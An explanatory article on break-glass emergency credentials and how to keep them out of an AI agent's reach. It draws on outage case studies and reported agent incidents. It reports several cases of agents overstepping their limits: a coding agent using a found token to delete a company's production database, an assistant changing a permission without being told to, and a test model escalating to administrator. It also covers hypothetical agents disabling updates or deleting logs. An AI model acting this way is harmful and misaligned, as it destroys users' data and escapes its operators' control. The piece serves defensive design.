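# Break-glass credentials: emergency access that people hold and an automated agent cannot reach

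## What a break-glass credential is, and what an automated agent changes

A break-glass credential is a sign-in or key that people keep in reserve for when the normal way of administering a computer system fails. It might be an administrator account whose password is kept in a safe, or a small hardware key that opens a company's cloud account while the company's own sign-in service is down. The name comes from fire alarms kept behind a pane of glass. People break the glass only in an emergency, and the broken pane shows that someone has used the alarm. Unlike a fire alarm, which anyone in the building may pull, a break-glass credential should be held by only a handful of people.

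Organisations need emergency access because they have concentrated ordinary access in one place. Many use an identity provider, a service that checks who is signing in and tells other systems. AWS's *SEC02-BP04 Rely on a centralized identity provider*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends using one because administrators can create, revoke and audit access from a single location. When the identity provider goes down, everyone who depends on it loses access at once. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* gives the example of an identity provider that stays down for four hours while customer traffic spikes. The servers still work, but the engineer who needs to raise the limit on how many the company may run cannot sign in.

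Access normally depends on two checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization decides whether that person or program may do what it asks. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on access control at Google, defines a breakglass mechanism as one that gives access in an emergency and "bypasses your authorization system completely". The emergency might be a bad update that makes the authorization system refuse legitimate requests on a large scale, including those from the engineers who could repair it. AWS's *Break glass access* defines it as a quick way for a person who lacks privileges on certain accounts to gain access in exceptional circumstances, through an approved process. Google's definition emphasizes the bypass and AWS's emphasizes the person and the process, but a usable credential needs all three.

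In practice, few such credentials bypass every control. Under Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts for Entra ID, its identity provider, the holder still signs in with a passkey or a certificate, but the account skips the sign-in policies and approval steps that could block an administrator in an emergency. Google replaces the software control with a physical one. Its networks normally don't trust anyone more because of their location, but Barrett and colleagues allow the network's emergency mechanism to work only from "panic rooms", which have additional locks and guards on physical entry.

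### The primary path and the emergency path

The primary path is the way administrators and automation normally sign in to a system and change it. The emergency path is everything needed to use the break-glass credential: the account, the key, the place where people keep it, the workstation, the network and the people. A privilege is a permission to read, change or delete something. A token is a string of characters that a person or program presents to get access. A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, without proof of identity.

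AWS's *Break glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* compares the primary and emergency paths into a cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's applications. On the primary path, an engineer signs in through the company's identity provider, receives an AWS role, and uses it to send commands to the cluster. The emergency path starts from an operator's identity in a separate AWS account. AWS's own token service validates the operator's signed request, and the cluster checks the caller against a list of permitted identities it already holds in memory. No step uses an outside directory, so the path still works if the identity provider fails, though not if the token service does.

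Physical dependencies matter too. If the hardware key is kept in a room whose badge reader relies on the identity provider, a failure of that provider blocks emergency access along with normal access, even if the emergency account is set up well.

### An ordinary lockout

Administrators can lose a system without anything breaking. Among its reasons for keeping emergency accounts, Microsoft lists a case that arises entirely from settings.

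In Entra ID, the Global Administrator role has very wide powers, and holders of the Privileged Role Administrator role manage who gets which role. An organisation can make a person's role active, which means that its powers are always on (a standing privilege), or eligible, which means that the person must activate the role before using it. Suppose the organisation makes every assignment of both roles eligible and requires approval for each activation. If it names no approvers, Entra ID falls back on the people whose Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator role is active, and there are none. If it names approvers but someone later removes their accounts from the directory, nobody is left to approve requests either. In both cases, no administrator can activate either role.

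Every password still works, and no service is down. The individual settings are mostly good practice, since an attacker who steals an account with a standing privilege can use it immediately. Microsoft's remedy is to keep at least two emergency accounts on which the Global Administrator role is permanently active. A holder who signs in with one of them is an active administrator and can approve the waiting requests. The drawback is that these accounts have the standing privilege the organisation had been trying to get rid of.

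### What the term leaves out

Just-in-time access resembles break-glass access, but it depends on a working request system, a working identity provider and a live approver, and a break-glass credential has to work without them. In just-in-time access, a user asks for a permission, someone approves, and the user receives credentials that expire after a limited time. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends this for most incidents and reserves break-glass access for when the federated sign-in itself is unavailable because of an outage, a misconfiguration or an attack. The two categories are not entirely separate, because Barrett and colleagues also call a broad grant of access on a second person's approval a valuable breakglass mechanism for unusual actions. Such a grant helps when nobody foresaw the task, but not when the approval system itself has failed, as in the lockout above.

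An organisation needs both backups and break-glass credentials. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the copies of data that Railway, a hosting company, keeps off site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Such backups do not give anyone the access needed to start a restore, and an administrator with full access cannot restore data that has no copy. A break-glass credential also differs from access that a vendor or a state keeps for itself, because an outsider decides when to use that access.

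Some companies that sell access software use the term in the opposite sense. Prefactor's glossary entry *Break-Glass Access (Agent)* defines it as an emergency procedure that grants an AI agent elevated permissions outside the normal approval workflow. hoop.dev's *Secure, Automated Break-Glass Access for Non-Human Identities* also gives the emergency powers to software, but a human decides whether to grant them. These two vendor pages show only that some people use the term this way, but confusing the two senses can do damage. hoop.dev advises building break-glass procedures into the automated pipeline that deploys software. This makes sense for a program that briefly needs extra powers, but it would put a credential meant for people where an agent may well be working. From here on, a break-glass credential always means one that people hold.

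### What an agent adds to an outage

An agent is software, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions on a system without a person approving each one. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never broad access to critical systems. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would have little reason to worry about agents reaching its emergency access, but products already on sale let agents do more than the advice allows.

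Some agents hold administrative rights of their own. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes an agent for running cloud systems that has its own identity. A customer can set it up at a "Privileged" level, with roles that let it change the resources it manages. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes a second setting, the run mode, which controls whether the agent asks before it acts. Other agents use someone else's rights. In a survey by Delinea, a vendor of identity-security software, IT leaders reported that agents work with the permissions of whoever launches them, including privileges the employee has accumulated over years. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that 42% of the IT and security leaders in the survey had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when its session ended. Delinea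 sells a remedy for this, so the figure deserves some caution, but many of these tools do sign in with the user's permissions.

An agent may end up using more access than an administrator granted it. SecurityWeek describes a security test in which a Claude model strayed onto an outside company's system, found a stored password, used it to become administrator and collected more credentials. This is weaker evidence about agents that do routine maintenance, because searching for passwords is part of a hacking exercise. But a coding agent doing routine work also used a credential it had found, deleting the production database of PocketOS, a software company, with a token from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, by the founder's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

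An agent can act so quickly that people have less chance to stop a mistake. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a practitioner's column in Biometric Update, describes an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the assistant skipped the request and, within seconds, tried to change the permission directly without being told to. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and can make matters worse. He works for the company that hosted the PocketOS database, so he has a stake in where the blame falls, but the contrast between people and agents holds either way. When an agent last exceeded its intended scope, fewer than one in five organisations in the Delinea survey noticed while it was happening.

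The agent itself may also cause the emergency. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems. Far less serious behaviour can also cause an emergency. In one hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent tasked with maximising uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. In another, a patching agent deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider's prompt asked it to clean them up. Neither scenario requires an agent that aims to resist administrators, and in both the agent still works and still has valid rights.

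A running agent can keep changing settings, revoking sessions or undoing what administrators have just done while people get the emergency key out of the safe, whereas a failed identity provider just stays down. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends that organisations write emergency instructions for agents that fail completely and for those that behave unexpectedly. One of its suggested triggers for switching to manual work is an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. That would catch a failing agent, but it could miss one that successfully carries out the wrong actions, because such an agent might produce no errors.

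### Four requirements

An emergency path that has to serve in both kinds of emergency must meet four requirements:

1. The path works when the primary path does not.
2. The agent cannot use it.
3. The agent cannot alter, disable or destroy it.
4. People see every use.

"Cannot" here means that permissions and physical facts prevent the agent from reaching the emergency access path. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. The path must be outside the agent's reach, which is everything the agent's identity can read, use, reset, alter or destroy, directly or through a chain of other identities and machines.

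An agent that cannot sign in with an emergency account might still delete it. An account with the widest powers that nobody has used for months is an obvious candidate for removal by an automated cleanup program, so Microsoft tells customers to exclude these credentials from automated cleanup. An agent assigned to reduce standing privilege could also cause the approver lockout on its own by changing the last active administrator role to eligible.

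Keeping an emergency account available to people can make it harder to keep an agent out. Microsoft tells customers to exclude these accounts from every policy that blocks or restricts sign-in, because a rule such as requiring a company-managed computer could lock the holder out during an emergency. The same rule might have stopped an agent that had obtained the credential. Without it, keeping the agent out depends on the sign-in method, such as a hardware key that someone has to touch.

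Splitting a break-glass credential between two people makes it harder for an agent to use, but also harder for people in an emergency. AWS describes a common practice in which one trusted person has the password and another has the hardware key. An agent that finds the password in a file can't log in without the key. But if one of the two people is on a plane when the identity provider fails, nobody can log in with that credential, which is one reason AWS wants at least two break-glass users.

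Protection against tampering can also hinder a repair. AWS recommends an organisation-wide rule against deleting or modifying the emergency roles. If a role lacks a permission needed for a repair during an incident, the rule stops a human administrator from adding it, just as it would stop an agent. Someone in the organisation's management account, which is exempt from such rules, can lift the rule. The management account therefore needs at least as much protection from the agent as the roles do.

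The more an emergency tool lets people do, the harder it is to see what they did with it. When the usual narrow tools cannot repair a system, people need an open session in which they can type any command. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log entry showing that someone opened such a session gives little information about what the person did there. A knowledgeable insider can also get around many of the tools that record sessions. A narrower emergency tool would leave a far better record, but it might not be able to fix the problem.

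## Deciding which failures the path must survive and how much power it carries

No emergency path can survive everything, so the design starts with a list of the emergencies it has to survive. For each one, the designer identifies what still works, because the path may depend only on that. The table covers six emergencies that an organisation with an agent should plan for. An operator account, in the last row, belongs to a person who sets the agent's instructions and permissions.

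| Emergency | What still works | What the path may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider down | The systems behind it, accounts local to those systems, the network, phones | An account created in the system it opens, with a sign-in method that the identity provider does not check |
| Sign-in policy misconfigured | The identity provider, the network, every password, often sessions that are already open | An account that the policy does not cover and whose administrator role is already active |
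| Network or name service down | Machines with power, their local consoles, other companies' networks, people who can travel | A connection from another provider, numerical addresses on paper, physical entry to the machines |
| Administrators gone | All the technology | A credential that belongs to no single person, and instructions that a trained stranger can follow |
| Agent in error | Whatever the agent cannot change | Accounts, tools and logs outside the agent's reach, including a way to stop the agent |
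| Agent or its operator account compromised | Whatever neither the agent nor the operator can change | Accounts, approvers, workstations and logs outside the reach of both |

After an outage or a lockout, people can usually see what has stopped. When the agent causes the emergency, most systems may keep running, but people can no longer trust anything the agent can alter. For example, an approval page may load normally but show an approver list that the agent has edited. Nobody knows in advance what the agent will damage, so the designer should treat everything it can reach as lost.

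To test a path, the designer lists everything the path needs and everything the emergency takes away. The path survives if the two lists share no items. Where a step has an alternative, such as a second phone network, the step fails only if the emergency takes away both. No single path has to survive all six emergencies, but at least one path has to survive each of them. Emergencies can also cause one another. If an agent locks the administrators out by rewriting a sign-in policy, it is still running afterwards, so the path has to survive a lockout and a misbehaving agent at the same time.

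The identity-provider row needs care because many companies use a chain of identity providers. Brandon Colley, a security consultant writing for Practical 365, argues that an emergency account must originate in the system it protects. Microsoft applies this to Entra ID by asking for "cloud-only" accounts, which exist only in Entra ID. Such an account still works when a company's own sign-in server fails and Entra ID can no longer redirect users to it, but not when Entra ID itself fails. A company whose engineers reach AWS through Entra ID therefore needs separate emergency users inside AWS.

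### Listing what the path needs

It is easier to find dependencies by tracing a person's steps than by studying a network diagram. Suppose an engineer is asleep at home when the alarm goes off. The alarm has to reach her phone over a mobile network. To get into the office, she needs a badge, a working badge reader and the server it checks. To log in, she needs the combination to the safe, a computer that starts, a network connection, a name server to look up the cloud console's address, and an account. To repair anything, she also needs logs and instructions, and perhaps a colleague who has the other half of the credential.

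The designer then asks what each of those items depends on, and keeps going until the chain reaches something that depends on nothing else from the company, such as a printed page, a mechanical lock or another company's phone network. A dependency is circular if the chain leads back to what people are trying to repair.

Some circular dependencies stay hidden for years. Suppose a company's password manager needs a smart card whenever it restarts, and the company keeps the card in a safe whose combination is stored in the password manager. Nobody needs the card while the password manager is running, so the problem can go unnoticed until a crash. Staff then need the card to restart it but can't look up the combination. The designer can find this problem by asking what each item needs to start from cold, as well as what it needs to keep running.

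Colley describes a similar problem with Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for a company's own network. Microsoft advises restricting the built-in Administrator account to signing in at a domain controller, a server that checks sign-ins. This works if the company has a physical controller that someone can walk up to, but many companies now run all of theirs as virtual machines. If the platform hosting those machines fails, the emergency account is intact but there is no console at which to use it. Colley recommends that companies without a physical controller spread their virtual ones over several hosting platforms. Microsoft also says that emergency access to a company's own network and emergency access to its cloud services should not depend on each other.

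Emergency access must also survive a mobile network outage and an administrator's departure. An administrator who can confirm a sign-in only by phone call or text message cannot activate a role while the mobile network is down. Entra ID blocks deletion of the last Global Administrator account, but when that administrator leaves the company, someone may still delete or disable the account in the company's own directory. If an emergency account depends on a device, Microsoft asks for two network paths that don't share a failure mode, such as the building's wireless network and a mobile provider.

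Spares help only if they fail separately. Suppose each of two connections fails in one emergency out of fifty. If the failures are independent, both connections fail together in one emergency out of 2,500. If both run through the same telephone exchange, and the exchange fails in one emergency out of a hundred, they fail together at least that often. Adding a third connection through the same exchange would not bring the rate of total failure below one in a hundred.

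### Outages that disabled the repair tools

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, now Meta, lost the network that joins its data centres. According to the account it published the next day (Facebook, 2021), someone ran a command during routine maintenance to assess the network's spare capacity, and it disconnected every data centre. A checking tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Facebook's name servers were still running, but they stop announcing their addresses to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres, so nobody outside could find them.

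Engineers could not reach the data centres over the usual network, and many of the tools they used to investigate outages needed the name service. Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main network fails, was also down, and the company does not explain why. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where getting in and starting work took extra time because Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even for someone standing next to them.

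Employees also told a New York Times reporter that their badges no longer opened Facebook's buildings, as Krebs on Security (2021) noted that afternoon. Staff lost email and internal messaging too, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). Facebook's account does not mention badges, and a failed badge reader at an office does not prove that data-centre doors also failed, but it does show why doors belong on the list.

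Facebook gives no clock times for the outage. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks from outside, put it at more than seven hours, while a summary by Plushcap has it running from about 15:51 to 21:20 UTC, when Facebook reconnected to the internet. The apps may have taken longer to recover than the network. Facebook had for years rehearsed the loss of a service, a data centre or a whole region, but never the loss of the entire network connecting them. It still considered its physical and system security worth the slower recovery. That is defensible for a rare outage, but an agent still making changes while engineers drive to a data centre would make the delay more harmful.

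A longer outage at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, cut off more than 12 million customers on 8 July 2022. The most detailed public account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy wrote for the Canadian regulator, mainly from Rogers's own answers. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter from the settings of some routers. By 4:58, a flood of routing data had overwhelmed the network's core routers, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic.

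The company's management network, which engineers use to reach and repair routers, ran over the same core. Its operations centre had no backup link from another provider, and most staff relied on Rogers phones and Rogers internet at home. Staff reached the operations centre two hours and seven minutes after the deletion. Nearly five hours in, Rogers was sending SIM cards from competing carriers to its remote sites so that employees could talk to one another. It took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Staff got the corporate remote-access network back after 19 hours and kept restoring customer services until 7:00 the next morning.

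An emergency account on the routers would not have been enough to end the Rogers outage quickly. Engineers at first had no access to the error logs, and Rogers had made several changes that night, so they did not know which one to undo. They first worked on the wrong routers. Emergency access therefore has to include the evidence people need to diagnose a failure as well as the controls they need to fix it.

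The Rogers outage also shows that two connections that look separate can fail together. A business that relied on Rogers for both its office wireless network and its mobile phones would have had both of the connections in Microsoft's example and lost them at the same time. Rogers afterwards built a physically separate management network, added links from other providers and gave backup phones to everyone on its incident teams.

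Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, uses its own security products to control its staff's access. Its network began to fail at 11:20 UTC on November 18, 2025, according to its chief executive (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that the network's central traffic software reads, and the software crashed. Access, the company's sign-in product, stopped accepting most new sign-ins. Turnstile, which tests whether a visitor is human, stopped loading. Because the login page of Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile, most customers who were not already signed in could not log in to change their settings.

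People with open Access sessions kept them. At 13:05 engineers switched Access and a data store called Workers KV to an older version of the traffic software, which reduced the damage. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, but from 14:40 to 15:30 a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard. All systems were normal at 17:06. An emergency path that begins with a public login page could be overloaded in the same way just after a repair.

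*Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes an earlier outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes, in which the storage beneath Workers KV failed and Access and Turnstile failed with it. In November the storage kept working, but the traffic software in front of Workers KV failed. A designer who had protected Access only against the June cause would have missed the November one, so it is safer to list the component that can fail than the way it failed last time.

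In *Code Orange: Fail Small*, its repair plan of December 2025, Cloudflare admitted that its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed during the November outage and a shorter one on 5 December, and that circular dependencies had slowed them further. (The November failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes according to the plan, but Prince's times give just over three hours until most traffic recovered.) The company then listed every tool that staff need to see, debug and change its systems. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had emergency scripts and backup ways to authorize staff on 18 key services. Previously, only a handful of people could use its emergency paths, which opened only a limited set of tools.

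Giving more people access to those paths makes sense after an outage in which too few could act, but it also creates more accounts and scripts that software must not be able to use. Cloudflare uses AI agents for work ranging from design review to incident analysis, but it does not describe how it keeps them from using the emergency scripts.

Google had an alternative ready when something similar happened. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a Friday when a worldwide configuration change made nearly all of the company's externally facing systems crash repeatedly. Many internal tools ran on the same infrastructure and failed too. Some on-call engineers thought the office network had broken and went to the panic rooms, the guarded rooms described earlier, which have backup access to the production systems. Google's separate communication channels and command-line tools also kept working.

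The engineer who had made the change, however, reversed it within five minutes. Google considers it luck that this engineer was reading the channels where colleagues were complaining. The rooms were open and connected when people needed them, but the outage was too short to show how well a long repair from inside them would have gone. Google found that its engineers needed more practice with the emergency tools, and that debugging would have become much harder if the outage had lasted.

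### How much power the credential should carry

An emergency credential has to give people enough access to make the repair. Microsoft assigns its emergency accounts the Global Administrator role. Commvault's *Break-glass account* describes a much narrower account for the company's backup software. That account can only manage users and change identity-provider settings. It exists for cases such as a locked administrator account, a failed external sign-in service or misconfigured two-factor authentication.

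The narrow account is enough for those cases because it puts a regular administrator back in control, and that person can do the rest through the primary path. The record is also easier to review because a reviewer only has to check two kinds of change. The limit offers only partial protection, since an account that can restore administrators can probably also create one. A thief could therefore reach full power in two steps instead of one, although the extra step takes time and leaves an entry in the log.

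The narrow account is a poor fit when the agent makes the error. If an agent deletes data, for example, someone has to start a restore. Commvault's emergency account cannot do that directly, so its holder must first recover an administrator account that can. If the agent keeps disabling administrators, the holder may have to recover the same account repeatedly. Microsoft asks for at least two break-glass accounts, but Commvault allows only one per company, which leaves no spare if someone loses or locks it.

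Another case in Google's *Emergency Response* shows which powers people need first when automation fails. A program for retiring servers received an empty list of machines, treated it as a list of all of them, and began wiping the disks in all of Google's small server installations worldwide. The on-call engineers disabled all of their team's automation, then stopped or froze other automation and maintenance work. They moved the traffic elsewhere within an hour, but rebuilding most of the capacity took three days. The program had also removed the monitoring for the machines it was wiping, so engineers had to restore it to see the extent of the damage.

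That program followed fixed rules and did not adapt when people intervened, so the case offers little evidence about an agent that does. But responders would still stop the automation first, then restore visibility, then make repairs. The permission to stop an agent can be very narrow, since it only needs to cover disabling the agent's identity and ending its sessions. An organisation can safely give that permission to every on-call engineer on the primary path, because using it by mistake does little more than interrupt some automation. The emergency path needs the same permission in case the agent has damaged the primary path.

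Broad power is hard to avoid for repair, because an agent that manages cloud accounts may have changed roles, network rules, storage and keys, and nobody can write a narrow role in advance for an unknown combination of changes. Emergency credentials should therefore give full administrative power over each system the agent can damage. A Global Administrator in Entra ID does not automatically control a router or every outside service, and Microsoft notes that most organisations need emergency accounts for those systems too. Separate credentials for each system limit what a thief gains by stealing one.

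### A permanent role or one granted on request

Microsoft's emergency accounts have a permanently active role and are exempt from policies that block sign-in. To set up the exemption, administrators put the accounts in a dedicated group and exclude that group from each blocking policy. Policies that only report what they would have done need no exclusion.

Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, call the traditional approach "fundamentally flawed". In their design, an emergency account has no standing permissions, and its holder can use it only to request powerful access. Several authorized people must approve the request, and the system removes the access automatically after a short time. Each activation alerts the security team. Someone who stole the account would gain nothing without also deceiving or compromising the approvers.

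There is little evidence for the stronger claim that permanently privileged emergency accounts help cause breaches. Bistolfi and two colleagues cite an intrusion at Microsoft and say the account involved had exactly this type of elevated access. But they also describe it as an old test account that had accumulated privileges, not an emergency account with its credential locked in a safe. Two of the three work for AlienGiraffe AI and the third advises it, and their white paper promotes an architecture built on temporary access to data. The general point that unused privileges help intruders is still sound.

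The two designs fare differently across the six emergencies:

| Emergency | Permanent role, exempt from blocking policies | Role on request, with several approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider down | Works if the account is local to the system | Works only if the requester, the approvers and the approval system all avoid that provider |
| Sign-in policy misconfigured | Works | Fails if the policy also blocks the approvers |
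| Network or name service down | Works once one holder has a connection | Needs a connection for every participant and for the approval system |
| Administrators gone | Works if one holder of the credential remains | Fails if too few approvers remain |
| Agent in error | Works at once if the account is outside the agent's reach | Works after a delay if the approval system is intact, but access may expire during the repair |
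| Agent or its operator account compromised | Works if the attacker cannot edit the account, its role or its exemption | Fails if the attacker controls the approval system |

An agent could come to control the approval system without anyone intending it. If a company runs its approval tool in the same cloud accounts that the agent manages, the agent can probably change the tool's code, its database or the role it uses. It could then block people by removing approvers or leaving requests unanswered. It could also approve its own requests, which would make the approval system worse than having none, because the agent could use it to obtain emergency power.

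Adding approvers would not help if the agent can reach all of them through one tool. Barrett and colleagues describe this weakness in approval schemes at large organisations, where all approvers use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. They suggest also requiring confirmation on a separately secured phone for the riskiest operations. This helps only if the agent manages neither the phones nor the service that collects the confirmations.

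A company could put the approval system in a separate account that the agent cannot reach. That would deal with much of the problem, but the approval system must be able to grant powerful access at any moment. This would move the standing privilege from an account that a person uses perhaps twice a year to a program that runs all the time. Someone also has to administer the program and needs a way in when it breaks.

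Microsoft's permanent role is better for the last resort because it depends on less. Access on request suits all other cases, including most incidents, where the approvers and their tools still work. It suits the main subject of Bistolfi and colleagues, access to individual records in databases. Their requirement that several people be involved is worth keeping for the last resort too, and a company can meet it without software by dividing the physical credential between holders.

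The permanent role also depends on the emergency accounts' exemption from blocking policies. Colley warns that leaving the accounts under these policies creates a circular dependency, because only an administrator who can sign in can correct a policy that prevents administrators from signing in. An agent that can edit the group of emergency accounts can remove an account from it, which subjects that account to every blocking policy. It could also add an account of its own, an abuse covered in the later discussion of backdoors. The group, the policies that refer to it and the role assignments therefore go on the list of things the agent must not change.

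Microsoft also recommends preparing spare policies that administrators can enable during an outage to restore access for important users. Someone has to sign in with the emergency account first to enable them.

### A company of 200 people

A hypothetical company has 200 people. Staff sign in through Entra ID, which also gives engineers access to the company's AWS accounts. An agent manages those accounts day and night with an administrator role in each, and five engineers supervise the agent. The company has registered two hardware keys to two emergency accounts in Entra ID and put the keys in an office safe. It now considers its emergency access complete.

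The engineers list what it would take to use one of the keys at night. The office badge reader relies on Entra ID. The safe's combination is in a password manager that requires an Entra ID sign-in. The instructions are on an internal website in one of the AWS accounts, and so are the logs. The only suitable laptop takes its settings from a management tool that the agent can operate. The office internet line and all five engineers' phones use the same carrier.

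When Entra ID is down, nobody can open the door or look up the combination. Even someone who already had a key couldn't sign in, because the emergency accounts are in Entra ID too. The company needs two emergency users inside AWS, and for this failure they matter more than the accounts it already has. These users can keep the servers running during the outage, but the company has to wait for Microsoft to repair Entra ID.

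Most of the other repairs are cheap. The company fits a mechanical lock beside the badge reader. The holders memorise the combination, and a sealed copy stays outside the office. The company prints the instructions, with phone numbers and the addresses of both consoles, and buys two SIM cards from a carrier whose network is separate from the office's. It sets aside a laptop that the agent cannot manage and sends a copy of the logs to an AWS account where the agent has no role. A firm this size cannot afford Google's guarded rooms or a management network like the one Rogers built, but it has less need of them because it does not run a global network.

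All five engineers travel to the same conference each year, and they could all resign. So the company trains its finance director and an office manager to use the credentials with an outside consultant on the phone. The two employees only need to know enough to get into the cloud accounts, stop the agent and give a qualified person access.

The company gives the Entra ID emergency accounts the full Global Administrator role, because someone may have to use them to correct any policy or role. The AWS emergency users get full administrative power over every account the agent manages and over the management account that sets rules for the others. On the primary path, each on-call engineer gets a narrow permission to disable the agent. For ordinary incidents, engineers request wider access and a colleague approves it.

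The engineers then test the hardest combination of failures, in which an attacker takes over the everyday account of an engineer who supervises the agent. The attacker uses it to rewrite a sign-in policy in Entra ID, which locks out every other engineer, and to instruct the agent to undo any repair in AWS. The approval tool runs in an AWS account that the agent manages, so the engineers assume they have lost it too. The emergency accounts still work if neither the agent nor the compromised account can edit them, their roles or the exemption group.

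They then notice that all five engineers have the Global Administrator role permanently active on their everyday accounts, which would let the attacker rewrite the policy and delete the emergency accounts before locking anyone out. The company makes the role available to the engineers only on request, with a colleague's approval, and keeps it permanently active only on the two emergency accounts. The approval runs inside Entra ID, where the agent has no rights. An attacker who takes over one engineer's account would then have to deceive a second engineer, though one who takes over both accounts could still succeed. Even then, the AWS emergency users give some protection, provided that nobody's Entra ID account can delete them.

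## Finding and cutting the agent's routes to the emergency path

A coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms and stores its data with Railway. PocketOS had never meant to let the agent delete anything. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for tests. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database.

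The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other command in Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

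Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, lists three kinds: tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, down to a single environment such as staging. He also lists a sign-in scheme with finer permissions for outside apps. PocketOS had the widest kind of token, and Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have failed on the production volume. But the three kinds of token limit where a command works, and Crane also complained that he could not limit which commands a token allowed.

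Reports also differ on whether the data was recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and printed Crane's 27 April message confirming a recovery. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and that the backups had looked unavailable on Railway's dashboard because the API call had also deleted their records. The later accounts are more reliable, since Crane wrote his long post before the recovery. Still, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether a recovery was possible, and he could not find out for himself.

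When critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he replied "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. For someone designing an emergency path, access given and access found are the same, because the agent can use any token in a file it can read. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account with minimal permissions. This is sensible but would not have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent used a credential that belonged to something else.

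### How common such credentials are

According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers exposed 28,649,024 new secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The count depends on who does the scanning; for 2024, GitGuardian found about 21 million, while GitHub reported 39 million.

An agent inside a company is more likely to find secrets in private code than in public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. If an agent can read ten internal repositories and each has an independent 32.2% chance of containing a secret, there is about a 98% chance (1 − 0.678¹⁰) that at least one contains a secret. Repositories at one company are not independent, so the true figure varies a lot between companies.

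Secrets also build up on the machines where agents work. GitGuardian analysed about 6,900 machines compromised by the Shai-Hulud 2 worm and found that 44% of them stored more than ten secrets each. The machines were not a random sample, but 59% were servers that build and deploy software, and such servers often have wide permissions.

Old secrets often still work. Of the secrets that were valid when GitGuardian found them in 2022, 64% were still active in 2026. The press release for GitGuardian's report (GitGuardian, 2026) also lists 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), citing the same research, notes that only 2,117 of these were valid, so the total overstates the immediate danger. Code changes written with the help of Claude Code, a coding agent, leaked secrets about twice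 as often as changes on GitHub overall, though GitGuardian says human mistakes may explain part of this. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, so it has an interest in large numbers.

These figures don't separate out break-glass credentials, but they do suggest where to look for copies of one. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian studied began in chat and other collaboration tools, where a colleague might have pasted the emergency password during an outage. The designer should search repositories, chats, tickets and shared documents for the emergency credential and replace it if a copy turns up.

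### Drawing the reach graph

A search for stray tokens finds only the first step of a route. To find the rest, the designer draws a graph in which each account, key, machine, program and data store is a node. An edge runs from A to B if holding A lets someone read, use, reset, alter or destroy B. The agent's reach is every node on a path that starts at the agent.

A standard method called breadth-first search finds this set:

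1. Mark the agent's identity, every credential on the machines where it runs, and the permissions of whoever launches it. Put them in a queue.
2. Take the first node from the queue and look at each edge that leaves it.
3. If the edge leads to an unmarked node, mark that node, note which node led to it, and add it to the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty.

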